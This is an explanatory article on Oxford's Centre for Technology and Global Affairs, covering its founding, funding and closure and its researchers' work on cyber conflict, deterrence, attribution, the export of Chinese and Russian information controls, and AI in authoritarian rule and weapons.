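# The Oxford Centre for Technology and Global Affairs: its research on technology, security and AI

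## How the Centre was founded, funded and closed

The Centre for Technology and Global Affairs (CTGA) was a research centre in the University of Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations (DPIR). It studied how cyber operations, artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies affect relations between states. Cyber operations use computer networks to steal information or disrupt the systems that depend on those networks. Lucas Kello, a scholar of international relations, directed the Centre, and the investor Artur Kluz paid for its founding through his firm, Kluz Ventures.

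The Centre for Technology and Global Affairs "is now closed", according to its home page, which is still online. Seminars ran under the Centre's name from November 2017 to January 2020, and its last dated publication is from April 2020.

### Origins in the Cyber Studies Programme

The Centre began as an expansion of the Cyber Studies Programme, which DPIR launched in 2014 with Kello as director. According to the University of Oxford's *The Cyber Studies Programme*, the European Social Fund and the Estonian Government funded the programme, and its researchers worked on the threat of cyber-attacks, online voting, and the privacy and security of digital identification systems. Estonia was also a research partner. The country had moved much of its public administration online, and the programme studied inventions such as e-residency, which gives foreigners an Estonian digital identity without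 requiring them to live there.

The programme also ran training sessions, including a three-day course that Kello and colleagues held in Tallinn in May 2015 for Estonian university students in non-technical fields. DPIR reported that the course combined lectures with a simulated cyber crisis, in which the students practised making decisions under uncertainty. *All Pages*, an index of the Centre for Technology and Global Affairs' website, lists five more sessions. The index mixes the older programme's events and papers with the Centre's own.

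In *Department launches new Centre for Technology and Global Affairs*, Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations described the Cyber Studies Programme as the new Centre's foundation and kept it as one of several research programmes. The department said it wanted something larger because, as it planned the Centre, cyberspace was disrupting world affairs, financial markets and domestic politics. It singled out the hacking around the 2016 US presidential election, when Russian military intelligence officers broke into Democratic Party officials' email accounts and the stolen messages then became public.

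That example suited a politics department. The intruders interfered in an American presidential race without wrecking machinery or starting a war, and a technical explanation of how they got into the accounts says little about why it mattered. Kello argued more generally in the announcement that the study of politics could no longer leave the technologies of its own time at the margin. His first book on the subject, *The Virtual Weapon and International Order*, had just come out.

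The Centre was active by the autumn of 2017, although 2018 often appears as its founding year. DPIR's *Centre previous news* dates the launch announcement to 9 November 2017, but the name was in use a little earlier. *Dr Lucas Kello*, a page on the university's events calendar, Oxford Talks, lists a talk under the Centre's name for 11 October 2017, by the Oxford researcher Jieun Baek on technology and regime survival in North Korea. The organisers cancelled that session and held the talk on 8 November instead. Two more seminars followed within about a week. Elsa Kania, of the Center for a New American Security in Washington, spoke on AI and military competition between the United States and China, and Krzysztof Szubert, then a deputy minister in the Polish government, spoke on the European Union's digital market.

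### The donor and the founding idea

The Centre's *About us* states that Kluz established it "through core funding from Kluz Ventures". Core funding supports an institution as a whole rather than a single project. When DPIR announced the gift, it did not state the sum or how much would go to posts, events or research.

Kluz trained as a lawyer and founded Kluz Ventures to invest in what the firm calls breakthrough technologies. A short biography, *Kluz, Artur*, also lists interests in space companies, health and wealth-management software, and a belief that technology should protect human dignity and "Western tradition". In an open letter on the Centre's website, *Building Bridges between Technology and the Future of Global Affairs*, he wrote that new technologies develop so fast that ethical and political decisions about their use fall behind, and their geopolitical effects go unrecognised.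 He also complained that there were too few public policies to help new technologies thrive for the benefit of society. He hoped the Centre would help with both problems by bringing academics together with technology companies and officials, and by proposing regulation that kept the benefits of innovation while reducing its dangers.

In the launch announcement, Kello, the director, emphasised important and understudied problems, while Kluz, the donor, emphasised improving human lives and named blockchain, AI and robotics as the fields where he expected the Centre's work to do so. (A blockchain is a ledger of transactions shared by many computers, the technique behind cryptocurrencies.) None of the three was among the stated topics of the Cyber Studies Programme, so Kluz's interests may partly explain the widening from one technology to several.

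Kluz, an investor in new technologies, also chaired the Centre's advisory board, while the Centre hoped to shape how governments regulate those technologies. The formal division of roles offered some protection, since the director, Kello, was a university academic and the board's role was advisory. But DPIR's announcement of the Centre did not describe the board's powers, and Kluz's influence cannot be judged from his title alone.

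Accounts differ on who first thought of the Centre. DPIR wrote that the "impetus and inspiration" came largely from Kluz's donation, and the Centre thanked him for his "founding vision". Mikolaj Firlej, a legal scholar who wrote his Oxford doctorate on the regulation of AI and autonomous weapons in the US Air Force, says in *Policy* (2023), a page of his personal website, that he created the idea for the Centre and played a critical role in establishing it. On another page of the site, *Bio* (2023), he says more modestly that he helped to establish it, coordinated its "development activities" (in universities the phrase usually means fundraising) and supported its AI programme as a research affiliate.

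These accounts can all be true. One person may have proposed a centre and another paid for it, while Kello's programme gave it staff, a subject and a reputation to build on. The donation is the best documented of these contributions. Firlej's claim to the idea rests on his own statement, made more than five years later. DPIR's announcement does not mention him, but launch announcements are written partly to thank donors, so the omission of someone junior is weak evidence against his claim.

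### Organisation and research areas

The Centre was more a network than a body of full-time staff. DPIR listed its members as faculty, senior visiting fellows, researchers, postgraduate students, and experts from other Oxford departments and other universities. Many had their main post elsewhere. For example, Max Smeets, who studied cyberweapons, was a research associate of the Centre while he was a fellow at Stanford University.

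DPIR announced six research areas: cyber issues, AI, robotics, outer space, nuclear issues and blockchain. Kello's page on Oxford Talks lists about thirty seminars held under the Centre's name. Roughly half dealt with cybersecurity or cyber conflict, seven with AI, algorithms or autonomous weapons, one with the governance of space and one with electronic money. None had nuclear weapons as its main subject. The page covers only events in which Kello had a part, so it probably overstates the share of cyber topics, his own field. Even so, the emphasis on cyber fits a centre that had grown out of a cyber programme and had only recently added the other subjects.

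Several terms recur in this work:

- A **cyberweapon** is software made to damage or disrupt computer systems, or what those systems control, for a political or military purpose.
- **Deterrence** means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that it will fail or cost too much.
- **Attribution** is establishing who carried out a cyber operation, and deciding whether to say so in public. Deterrence by punishment depends on it, because a government cannot credibly threaten an attacker whom it cannot identify.
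- An **autonomous weapon** can select and attack targets without a further human decision.
- **Information controls** are the laws, technology and practices by which a state censors and watches communication.

The Centre described itself as the first global research initiative on technology in a political science department at any of the world's major universities, and DPIR used the same words at the launch. Neither supported the claim with a comparison, and it covers only initiatives inside political science departments. The Centre may have been the first of its kind within political science, but the Oxford Internet Institute, a separate department at the university, was already studying the politics of digital technology. The University of Oxford's *Unit-level environment template (REF5b)* (2021), part of its submission to the national assessment of research at British universities (the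 Research Excellence Framework), describes the institute's main focus as the social science of the internet.

### The closure

On the Centre's website, Oxford has given neither a date nor a reason for the closure. The notice is a single sentence, and the site's page index contains no announcement or explanation. Surviving records narrow down the date.

The last seminar under the Centre's name took place on 15 January 2020, when Neil Renic of the University of Hamburg spoke on the regulation of autonomous weapons. The last item in DPIR's *CTGA publication archive* is a report on a space-policy workshop, dated 18 April 2020. A copy of the Centre's home page stored on 19 April 2024 appears to carry the closure notice, so the Centre probably closed formally between April 2020 and April 2024.

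The Centre's activity seems to have dwindled well before the notice went up. The calendar lists five seminars under its name in Oxford's second term (January to March) of 2019, but only Renic's in the same term of 2020, although the pandemic did not stop in-person events until March. Kello's talk on the Balkans and cybersecurity on 26 February 2020 was part of a series run by Oxford's centre for South East European studies. His later talks on the calendar also belong to other series or carry no series name.

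The number of academic visitors also fell. Oxford's assessment document, which lists the Centre under its older name, Cyber Studies, records six visitors in 2017–18, five in 2018–19 and one in 2019–20. The pandemic probably does not explain the fall, because the total for the department and all the research centres in the same table rose from 23 to 31 in the final year. The numbers are small and cover only one part of the Centre's work, but they show a loss of activity, the cause of which is unknown.

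Nobody announced the closure, so out-of-date descriptions have survived. The Centre's own "About us" page has the notice at the top but still describes in the present tense the research that the Centre "produces". CERIS's *Lucas Kello*, a biography on the website of a Belgian teaching institute, still called Kello the Centre's director in July 2026.

### Kello and Oxford after the Centre

Kello stayed at DPIR. By August 2026 the department's profile page, *Lucas Kello*, gave his title as Professor of Technology and Geopolitics and did not mention the Centre. He also directs Oxford's Academic Centre of Excellence in Cyber Security Research, which is more a status than a new institute. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and its Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council award it jointly to universities with a strong record in the field. Oxford has held it since 2012. Cyber Security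 Oxford, the university's network for the subject, reported that the award was later renewed for five years; 21 universities were then in the scheme. Most of the work behind the award comes from computer scientists, including its first head at Oxford, Andrew Martin, who had taught with Kello on the Tallinn course.

Kello's DPIR profile now describes his interest in AI more specifically. In May 2025 it listed "Artificial intelligence", while the 2026 version lists "Artificial intelligence and algorithmic conflict", alongside cyber conflict, space security and the risks of quantum computing. On 23 February 2026 he joined a panel on how AI will affect defence, foreign and security policy. OxTalks' *Associate Professor Lucas Kello* lists it as a joint event of DPIR and St Antony's College. The other speakers were Pauline Neville-Jones, a former diplomat who sits on the House of Lords Science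 and Technology Committee, and Patricia Lewis. Two sitting MPs, Damian Hinds and Stella Creasy, presented the session. According to St Antony's College's *How AI will affect defence, foreign and security policy* (2026), the questions covered threats from states and other groups, conventional and hybrid warfare, and Britain's international relationships. The college does not record these seminars, so there is no public recording of Kello's remarks.

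Other Oxford bodies now work on much of what the Centre studied, though none presents itself as its successor. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International AI Governance* describes research on sharing AI's benefits, reducing its risks and preventing war, including how states could verify each other's compliance with an AI agreement. The Oxford Institute for Cyber and Technology Policy, at the Blavatnik School of Government, studies cyber governance, ransomware and the use of AI in war. It also trains officials from countries with weaker cyber defences.

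## Research on cyber conflict

Much of the best-known work in the Centre's publication archive is older than the Centre. Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations dates Florian Egloff's paper comparing hackers with privateers to March 2015 and Max Smeets's article on the short life of cyberweapons to February 2017. It dates Kello's *The Virtual Weapon and International Order* to August 2017, less than three months before the Centre's launch. Egloff and Smeets wrote their papers as doctoral students at Oxford and later became research affiliates of the Centre.

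Cyber research during the Centre's existence was often more practical. The archive for 2019 includes three papers on the shortage of cybersecurity skills, one on the European Union's industrial policy and one on how Britain organises the protection of its critical infrastructure. Some work was theoretical, including two August 2018 papers on offensive cyber operations, but reviewers and critics mostly took up Kello's ideas.

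### Kello's three degrees of revolution

In *The Virtual Weapon and International Order*, Kello asked how deeply a new technology can change relations between states. He distinguished three degrees of change, which the legal scholar Eichensehr (2018) summarised in the review *Today's Revolution*.

Kello calls the mildest degree systemic disruption. States still accept the same basic order, but a new technology upsets their usual dealings. He thinks cyberweapons have this effect because their behaviour is hard to predict, their users are hard to identify, and attack is easier than defence. Two cautious governments could then slide into a conflict that neither wants, for example if one mistakes the other's spying for preparation for an attack. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, shows how such a mistake could happen. The United States and Israel used it to damage centrifuges at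 Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, and it also infected computers in many other countries. Its destructive code worked only at Natanz, but an official who found it elsewhere could not have known that at once. Stuxnet is a weaker example of systemic disruption itself, because Iran hardly shared its attackers' aims.

Systemic revision goes further, because the technology helps a state that rejects the shared purposes of the existing order or the accepted limits on how states pursue them. Kello's historical examples include the Soviet Union's pursuit of world revolution. His cyber example is North Korea, whose hackers severely disrupted the networks of Sony Pictures in 2014. The attack allowed a poor and isolated government to hurt a large company inside the United States. Yet North Korea had rejected the international order long before it had hackers, and although the attack gave it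 a new way to harass an enemy, North Korea did not become noticeably more powerful.

The deepest degree, systems change, is a shift in who takes part in world politics, which Kello calls the "balance of players". In 2007, during a quarrel between Estonia and Russia, attackers flooded Estonian government and bank computers with traffic until services failed. Private hackers took part, and Estonian officials considered invoking NATO's collective defence clause. Kello argues that states face a "sovereignty gap": private actors can threaten a country, governments rely on private firms to protect it, and outsiders can push a crisis in a direction that no government chose. He does not, however, predict that states will disappear.

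According to Eichensehr, Kello finds all three kinds of change in cyberspace, to different degrees. This makes the scheme useful for sorting events but hard to refute, since almost any serious incident will fit one of its categories. A writer for the Marine Corps Association later applied the same categories to AI.

### Unpeace

Kello coined the word "unpeace" for lasting hostile activity between states that does more harm than normal peacetime rivalry but falls short of war. One of his examples in *Cyber legalism* (2021) is Russia's theft and release of Democratic Party emails in 2016. The operation physically harmed nobody, so by the usual legal tests it was not war. American leaders did not regard it as acceptable competition either, and John Bolton, a former national security adviser, called it an act of war.

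Kello argues that hack-and-leak operations differ from the espionage states have always practised, because a stolen secret normally loses value as more people learn it, whereas the purpose of these operations is to publish it. He also distinguishes unpeace from the wider "grey zone", a common term for hostility short of war that can include some violence.

The boundary is less clear when code breaks machinery. Stuxnet destroyed almost 1,000 centrifuges, and Kello accepts that lawyers can dispute whether it was a use of force. He also argues that the combined effects of recent cyber operations were greater than the damage from some isolated acts of conventional war, but he offers no common measure for comparing a disrupted election with a bombed building. The term is more useful as a name for a legal and political difficulty than as a category for counting cases.

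### Lindsay's objection

Jon Lindsay, a political scientist then at the University of California San Diego, thought cyber operations had changed far less than Kello believed. They debated this in *A Cyber Disagreement*, which appeared in *International Security* in 2014, after the journal had published an early version of Kello's theory.

Lindsay asked why major attacks were so rare if attack was so much easier than defence. Stuxnet was then the only known cyberattack that had damaged physical infrastructure, and it was expensive and difficult. The Bush administration had reportedly authorised $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme, in addition to the intelligence agencies' existing resources. The attackers spent years on planning and reconnaissance, and they reduced the plant's efficiency instead of wrecking it, apparently because they feared discovery. Iran's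 defenders, meanwhile, had left default passwords in place and known flaws unpatched.

Lindsay also doubted that a government could gain much politically from cyberweapons. A threat works only if the target believes it, but a government that describes its cyberweapon in convincing detail also tells the target what to repair. The advantage from a surprise attack fades unless conventional forces exploit it. He concluded that states use cyber operations for spying, protest and harassment because such operations are of little use for conquest or coercion. On this view, the activity that Kello would call unpeace is a sign of the limits of cyberweapons.

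Kello replied that he had never claimed that technology determines strategy. He pointed to a growing list of harms: the attacks on Estonia, the paralysis of Georgia's central bank in 2008, Stuxnet, and the Shamoon virus, which disabled tens of thousands of machines at the world's largest oil firm. Fear of retaliation might explain why nothing worse had happened, he wrote, noting that there had been no nuclear attacks either. He also granted, for the sake of argument, that cyberattacks were a poor tool of coercion and had caused no destruction equal to war. Even so, he argued, governments could blunder into a crisis or private hackers could start one.

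The nuclear comparison is weak because everyone had seen what nuclear weapons do, while the worst cyberattacks were conjecture. In *An Uneasy Unpeace*, a mostly friendly review of the 2017 book, Allison complained that Kello listed many things hackers could do but few they had done. Allison added that North Korea's nuclear and missile tests had sped up even though American cyber forces were surely doing their utmost against them. The war in Ukraine has since given the sceptics more support. According to an analysis published by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Russia's cyberattacks backfired by rallying Ukrainians and their foreign backers.

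None of this refutes Kello's narrower claim that private hackers can set off a diplomatic crisis. His main example is still Estonia, though, where the crisis passed without a NATO military response. Lindsay's argument about the balance of power is stronger, but Kello identified a real but smaller change in who can cause trouble.

### Punctuated deterrence

Kello developed his remedy most fully in *Striking Back* (2022). The book is the director's later work, published two years after the Centre's last dated publication, but the idea was already in the 2017 book. Kello starts from the failure to punish cyberattacks. After the Sony attack, James Clapper, then the US director of national intelligence, considered a cyber strike on North Korea. Government lawyers objected because the strike could have crossed other countries' networks, and the US government settled for sanctions on some generals.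 Kello argues that Western governments repeat this pattern because they look to international law for guidance, and it offers few clear rules on harm short of war.

Under punctuated deterrence, a government would announce beforehand that it will judge an adversary's hostile acts together rather than separately, then keep a running account of those acts and their combined harm. When the total passed a set level, the government would impose a concentrated penalty at a time and place of its choosing. The penalty need not involve computers. Kello suggests sanctioning whole industries, penalizing Russia in arms control talks, or strengthening security guarantees for Taiwan. Under the US military's current approach, "persistent engagement", operators continuously disrupt hostile hackers inside foreign networks.

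Kello treats the attacks on Estonia in 2007, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine after 2014 as parts of one Russian campaign to weaken confidence in NATO and the EU. Under his strategy, NATO governments would have recorded the Estonian attacks, warned Moscow that they would count towards a later penalty, and added the subsequent attacks to the record. After the operations in Ukraine, they might have imposed sanctions on a whole sector of the Russian economy and stated which incidents they were punishing. Rosenfield, a former US intelligence official, reports in *BOOK REVIEW*, a review of *Striking Back*, that Kello sees NATO as the forum in which willing members could organise such penalties.

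One difficulty with the example is that Georgia and Ukraine were not NATO members, so the allies would have had to agree to punish harm done to outsiders. Another is that Kello includes the Georgian case in the series, although elsewhere in the 2021 article he sets it aside because the attack on the central bank accompanied a military invasion.

Kello lets the defender set the threshold "as it wishes", which leaves the attacker to guess where it is. He cites the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling's observation that a vague line can make an attacker cautious, while an exact one invites it to go right up to the edge. But Kello also complains that Western vagueness about unpeace has encouraged attackers to assume a generous limit. His compromise is to be clear that punishment will follow a series of acts while keeping the threshold flexible. An attacker that misjudges the threshold may see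 the penalty as an unprovoked escalation and hit back. A government reluctant to punish can always decide that the threshold has not yet been reached.

Doubtful attribution makes matters worse because every mistake inflates the total, though a long campaign does leave more evidence, and repeated habits may expose the culprit. Suppose a government blames five incidents on one state, with an independent 80% chance of being right about each. It has about a 33% chance of being right about all five and about a 74% chance of being right about at least four. A careful government would therefore choose a penalty that it could still justify if one or two incidents turned out to be someone else's work, and that penalty would be less severe than Kello wants.

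Blagden, a security scholar at the University of Exeter, argues that an attacker that wants to coerce its victim must reveal what it values, so the victim can threaten those interests without knowing who the attacker is. This may work against an attacker that makes demands, but it helps little against quiet theft or an anonymous leak, and a third party could fake the motive.

The strategy also faces a legal problem, which Eichensehr raised about the 2017 version. A state may take countermeasures, acts that would otherwise be unlawful, to make an offender comply with the law, but not simply to punish it. The longer the delay, the more a countermeasure looks like punishment. Kello acknowledges this limit and adds that the law bars allies from taking countermeasures collectively, which is a difficulty because his strategy is built around NATO. He answers that the law is disputed, so Western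 governments would be breaking only their own strict interpretation of it. That answer may not satisfy governments that hope to bind Russia and China to the same interpretation.

### How long a cyberweapon lasts

Kello's preference for penalties outside cyberspace has a practical advantage, because cyberweapons do not stay usable for long. Most depend on a flaw in somebody else's software. Once someone reports the flaw to the software's maker, the maker can issue a patch, and the weapon stops working on every machine that has it installed. In *A Matter of Time*, Smeets argued that this makes cyberweapons different in kind from other weapons, as well as shorter-lived.

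Smeets attributed differences in how long cyberweapons last to the type of flaw, the attacker's means of access and the payload (the part of the program that does the harm), but also to the attacker and the defender. Victims immediately notice a program that wipes disks, for instance, while one that quietly copies files may survive for years. Slow defenders prolong a weapon's life, as at Natanz, where Stuxnet exploited some flaws that were already public. According to Hall and Rowe's *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons*, a victim has to detect the attack, find the flaw, take the weapon apart to learn how to recognise it, and then create and install a patch. Delay at any step leaves the weapon usable, so the common belief that each one works only once is too strong.

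According to Smeets, the short life of cyberweapons favours great powers, presumably because they have the resources to keep replacing them. He says it also calls for a different way of funding military cyber programmes, and may explain why states use cyberweapons less than spying tools. Lindsay's argument suggests another reason for that restraint, which is that states see little to gain from cyberattacks. It is hard for outsiders to tell which reason is holding states back.

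AI that finds flaws quickly could alter these lifespans. The Centre did not make this comparison, since the best test so far came in October 2026, years after its work had ended. That month the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, issued emergency patches for two critical flaws nicknamed PHP2Shell. Whittaker (2026) reported in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the flaws were more than a decade old. Researchers had found worrying bugs in 2024, but nobody could exploit them, so the maintainers left them alone. In 2026 a different team, from the firm Calif, used AI to help develop working attacks and reported them.

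AI thus exposed two long-hidden flaws, but it did so by turning bugs that looked harmless into working exploits. Defenders also had no clear head start. Arghire (2026) noted in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* that several security companies saw attempted attacks before the patches came out. The feared wave of website hacks mostly did not happen, and Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

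Sandle (2026), in *PHP2Shell exposes cybersecurity’s new AI paradox*, concluded that finding flaws is becoming easier than fixing them. If so, a cyber weapon's useful life will depend less on how long the flaw it exploits stays hidden and more on how fast owners install patches. A state that keeps flaws secret would face a greater risk that a rival's AI finds them too. Smaller states might also find flaws that once took a large agency to discover, which would weaken the advantage that Smeets saw for great powers. One emergency is too little evidence to settle this, and website software is a poor guide to industrial control systems, which owners may leave unchanged for years.

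### Hackers as privateers

*Cybersecurity and the Age of Privateering* (Egloff, 2015), a working paper from the years of the Cyber Studies Programme, compared cyberspace with the sea in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. In both, governments shared a largely ungoverned space with private actors, some of whom worked for them. Egloff thought the usual comparisons with the Cold War neglected how much the security environment had changed.

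| At sea | Rough counterpart online |
|---|---|
| Navies | Military and intelligence hackers |
| Privateers | Hackers who act with a state's help or consent |
| Pirates | Criminals who hack for profit |
| Mercantile companies | Large technology companies |

*Cybersecurity and the Age of Privateering*, a book chapter by Egloff (2017), describes two forms of privateering. In wartime, governments commissioned privately owned ships to attack enemy trade. In peacetime, they let private ships take goods of equal value from merchants of a nation they held responsible for a loss. The analogy with cyber conflict holds best for the trade-off governments face. They gain reach without paying for a full force of their own, but they also encourage armed people with their own interests. Egloff warned of unintended harm in both periods. States eventually came to depend on professional navies, and he saw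 a similar change in the militarisation of cyberspace.

The comparison between hackers and privateers fails in other respects. Privateers carried government commissions, whereas much of a hacker's value to a state comes from the state being able to deny the connection. Hackers can also work from home under a friendly government's protection, without having to sail to a target and risk capture. And a company whose designs have been copied still has them, unlike a merchant whose cargo was stolen.

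The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *A Case for Cyber Privateering* recommends that the United States employ digital privateers, partly to recover the cost of stolen intellectual property. Its author acknowledges the danger of escalation but expects technical controls to contain it. However, privateers cannot deprive a thief of a copied design by seizing it back. Egloff was warier, and the Centre for Technology and Global Affairs listed an article of his on the risks of adopting cyber privateering as policy.

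### Naming attackers and striking back

In his doctoral thesis, Egloff used the same history to study attribution, examining how attackers and defenders make political use of a hacker's closeness to a state. A government that benefits from hackers has reason to play down the link. The victim may stress it to hold that government responsible, or keep quiet to avoid a confrontation. Investigators can therefore identify a culprit long before ministers decide whether to name it. Egloff spoke at the Centre about the politics of that decision and published on it, so this part of his research took place during the Centre's existence.

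After hackers released emails from Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign in 2017, Macron condemned the leak as an attempt at "democratic destabilization", but French authorities did not name the hackers. Kello saw this as a missed chance, because naming culprits can, over time, establish what kind of behaviour to expect from them. But naming alone has had modest results. The United States charged five Chinese military hackers with stealing trade secrets, and Rosenfield calls the charges largely symbolic because the accused will probably never appear in an American court. Publishing the evidence can also show attackers how investigators identified them.

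If governments respond weakly, companies may want to strike back themselves. Kello discussed this possibility in a chapter on private-sector cyberweapons, which Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations lists under January 2019. The chapter dates from the Centre's period but returns to his 2017 book's question of whether arming companies is an adequate response to the sovereignty gap. "Active defence" is the usual term for measures that a defender takes outside its own network, the most aggressive of which is breaking into the attacker's computers.

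*Private Sector Cyber Defense* (Hoffman and Levite, 2017) argues that governments should create a legitimate space for active defense by companies, because governments lack the capacity to protect everyone. Kello's theory supports the point about capacity but also gives a reason to doubt the proposal, since he counts private intervention among the things that can push a crisis out of governments' control. Attackers often work through computers that belong to innocent people in other countries, so a company that retaliates against the wrong machine could draw its own government into a dispute with a state that had done nothing.

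## Research on AI and other new technologies

AI was a small part of what the Centre's researchers wrote about. The archive of Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations lists 48 titles, six of which mention AI or autonomous weapons. Two of the six are about the use of AI in organisations. The others are a report on AI and political systems, a US government white paper with one chapter by a Centre affiliate, and two journal articles by a visiting fellow. The Centre's most detailed study of technology and state power, a 2019 working paper on the export of censorship and surveillance, refers to facial recognition throughout but does not have AI in its title.

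Guests gave most of the talks on AI. According to Oxford Talks, Tantum Collins of the AI company DeepMind spoke in April 2018 on AI and the art of governance, Hal Hodson of *The Economist* spoke a month later on accountable algorithms, and Hubert Etienne of Facebook's AI research group spoke in November 2019 on the ethics of self-driving cars. These talks reflect the Centre's interests, but they are poor evidence of its own researchers' views.

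### Automation and democracy

Akin Unver, a visiting fellow from Kadir Has University in Istanbul, wrote the report on AI and political systems in 2018. He started from *Scientific American*'s question of whether democracy would survive big data and AI. According to the University of Oxford's *Artificial Intelligence, Authoritarianism and the Future of Political Systems*, a summary of the report, Unver argued that automation increasingly drives elections, political decisions and citizenship. His examples included targeted political advertising, facial recognition, automated exchanges that deepen polarisation, and online opinion polls that automation can easily skew. Skewed polls distort what politicians learn about voters' opinions.

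A more hopeful companion article, Unver's *Digital Challenges to Democracy*, described social media platforms as systems of political governance that make money by selling users' attention. Unver thought democracies were especially exposed because more of their citizens are online and because competition for attention rewards ever more extreme content. He still considered the internet a democratic space, if an imperfect one, and rejected some critics' conclusion that it was sliding into "networked feudalism". He proposed changing how platforms measure engagement and having a wider public debate about the human biases in algorithms, both of which depended on giving users more control over their data. These remedies suit commercial platforms in democracies but offer little to people whose governments own the surveillance cameras.

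### The export of Chinese and Russian controls

Valentin Weber, a doctoral student and research affiliate of the Centre, studied governments of that kind. He wrote a chapter on China for *AI, China, Russia, and the Global Order* (Ahmed, Bajema and colleagues, 2018), a volume for the US military's Strategic Multilayer Assessment programme. Weber described a "security-industrial complex" of state agencies, state-owned companies and private firms that sells China's information controls abroad. One state-owned company managed a $1.2 billion project in Venezuela that included 30,000 surveillance cameras. Weber nevertheless considered private firms the most important exporters, because profit drives them to look for new markets.

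He gave three reasons why other governments wanted the product. China had shown that a country could censor the internet and still grow rich. Its firms could improve their equipment in a huge home market. Above all, many rulers had watched protesters organise through social media in Iran in 2009 and during the Arab Spring, and wanted to prevent the same at home. James Lewis, another contributor to the volume, was more sceptical. He listed five factors that would limit the Chinese model's appeal and expected a competent United States to stay ahead.

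The following year Weber (2019), in *The Worldwide Web of Chinese and Russian Information Controls*, tried to count the countries involved. This was a Centre working paper, but Weber thanked the Open Technology Fund and a British research council for helping to pay for it. The fund gets its money from the US Congress, as Radio Free Asia's *Global Freedom Declines as Chinese, Russian Info Control Practices Spread, Says Study* noted, and was then part of Radio Free Asia.

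Weber divided information controls into surveillance, censorship, self-censorship and the strategic spreading of information. He considered surveillance central because a government that cannot see what people say does not know what to block or whom to intimidate. China can filter particular content, while Russia has cruder equipment and relies more on intimidation and propaganda. When Russia tried to block the messaging service Telegram, it knocked out large parts of its own internet.

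To trace the spread of these controls, Weber searched company reports, news articles and foreign laws for three signs:

- **Technology:** a government or its police use Chinese or Russian equipment for surveillance or censorship.
- **Imitation:** a government copies Chinese or Russian laws or techniques.
- **Training:** officials, companies or journalists attend courses or study trips.

He and three collaborators also used internet measurements to look for a type of Huawei device that can monitor and censor traffic, and found it in eight countries, including Italy and Spain. Weber placed a country in the "core" of an exporter's sphere if it showed every sign he had found for that exporter. China's core countries showed all three signs, and Russia's showed two, technology and imitation.

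| | Chinese controls | Russian controls |
|---|---|---|
| Countries reached | 102 | 28 |
| Countries in the core | 10 | 6 |
| Related grouping | Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of overseas investment | Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics |
| Recipients in that grouping | 84 (82%) | 7 (25%) |

Chinese or Russian controls had reached 110 countries, 20 of which had both. Weber concluded that controls spread most readily to countries with close ties to the exporter. The Belt and Road figure is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the initiative had 138 members, about 70% of the world's countries. A fairer comparison is between the shares of members and non-members that Chinese controls had reached, about 61% and 32%. That gap is still large, but poor countries that want cheap equipment may also be more likely to join. Russia's ties explain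 how deeply its controls took hold better than how widely they spread. Most recipients were outside the Commonwealth of Independent States, but all six core countries were current or former members.

The total of 110 also depends on a low threshold. Weber counted Australia because its journalists went on study trips to China. Imitation is a more demanding test, but Weber accepted statements of intent as evidence. In Tanzania, Huawei announced a "safe city" surveillance system in 2014, another Chinese firm supplied smart cameras in 2015, and journalists went to China for training in 2016. A deputy minister then praised China for replacing foreign websites with its own, and added, "We aren't there yet".

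Weber's most useful result is that democracies were much more common among the recipients than among the countries that imitated China or Russia. They made up 37% of the recipients, and many of them bought cameras that they could defend as a tool against street crime. Only one of the 19 imitators, Malaysia, was a democracy. Weber also found that the demand came from the buyers, with no sign that China or Russia had pressed anyone to adopt their controls.

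### Whether AI strengthens authoritarian rule

Weber's counts of where equipment went do not measure how well it worked, and he acknowledged that more surveillance does not necessarily mean more effective control. Researchers have since disagreed about how much AI adds.

*Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI does a great deal to enable authoritarianism. It points to systems that take in masses of data, reach conclusions nobody can inspect, and act on them without a human decision, such as city-wide face recognition and automatic removal of social media posts. A 2026 study by Jeba Sania, Marta Ziosi and Fazl Barez looks at authoritarian practices wherever they occur, instead of only at authoritarian states, which fits Weber's finding that democracies buy the same tools. The study finds that AI can extend the reach of such practices,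 make them cheaper and obscure who is accountable, according to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*.

According to the University of Georgia's *The "Calibration Dilemma"*, Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian argue that AI does not free an authoritarian government from uncertainty, because the government must still decide how suspicious a person has to look before the police act. Suppose a city of ten million people contains 1,000 protest organisers, and a system catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It flags 950 organisers and about 100,000 innocent people. If the police tighten the threshold so that the system wrongly flags only 0.1%, they harass about 10,000 innocent people, but the system might miss 400 organisers. Anastasopoulos says in Gultasli's interview, *Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos*, that both kinds of error,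 and sudden changes of threshold, can provoke resistance.

The two sides partly address different questions. AI clearly makes it easier to watch people, as Barez and Weber describe. Anastasopoulos and Lian show that easier surveillance can still lead to bad judgements. A government that is willing to arrest innocent people will feel the dilemma less, at least until the arrests create new opponents.

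### Weapons that refuse to fire

The Centre's main argument about AI in war came from Jai Galliott, a visiting fellow who worked at Australia's defence academy. *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* (Galliott and Scholz, 2018), an article in a US Air Force journal, proposed giving weapons just enough AI to call off an unlawful attack. A missile flying towards a target chosen by humans would check for a Red Cross symbol, a sign of surrender or a protected site, and would override the order to attack if it unexpectedly detected one.

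Galliott and Scholz called this "minimally-just" AI and contrasted it with "maximally-just" AI, which would judge for itself whether an attack was ethical. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had built a prototype of a maximally-just system, an "ethical governor" that checks proposed attacks against the laws of war. Galliott and Scholz thought such a system was too likely to go wrong. It has to weigh conflicting considerations, such as whether the military gain justifies the expected civilian deaths, and a mistake could kill people. Their own system would need only a short list of prohibitions and could only hold fire.

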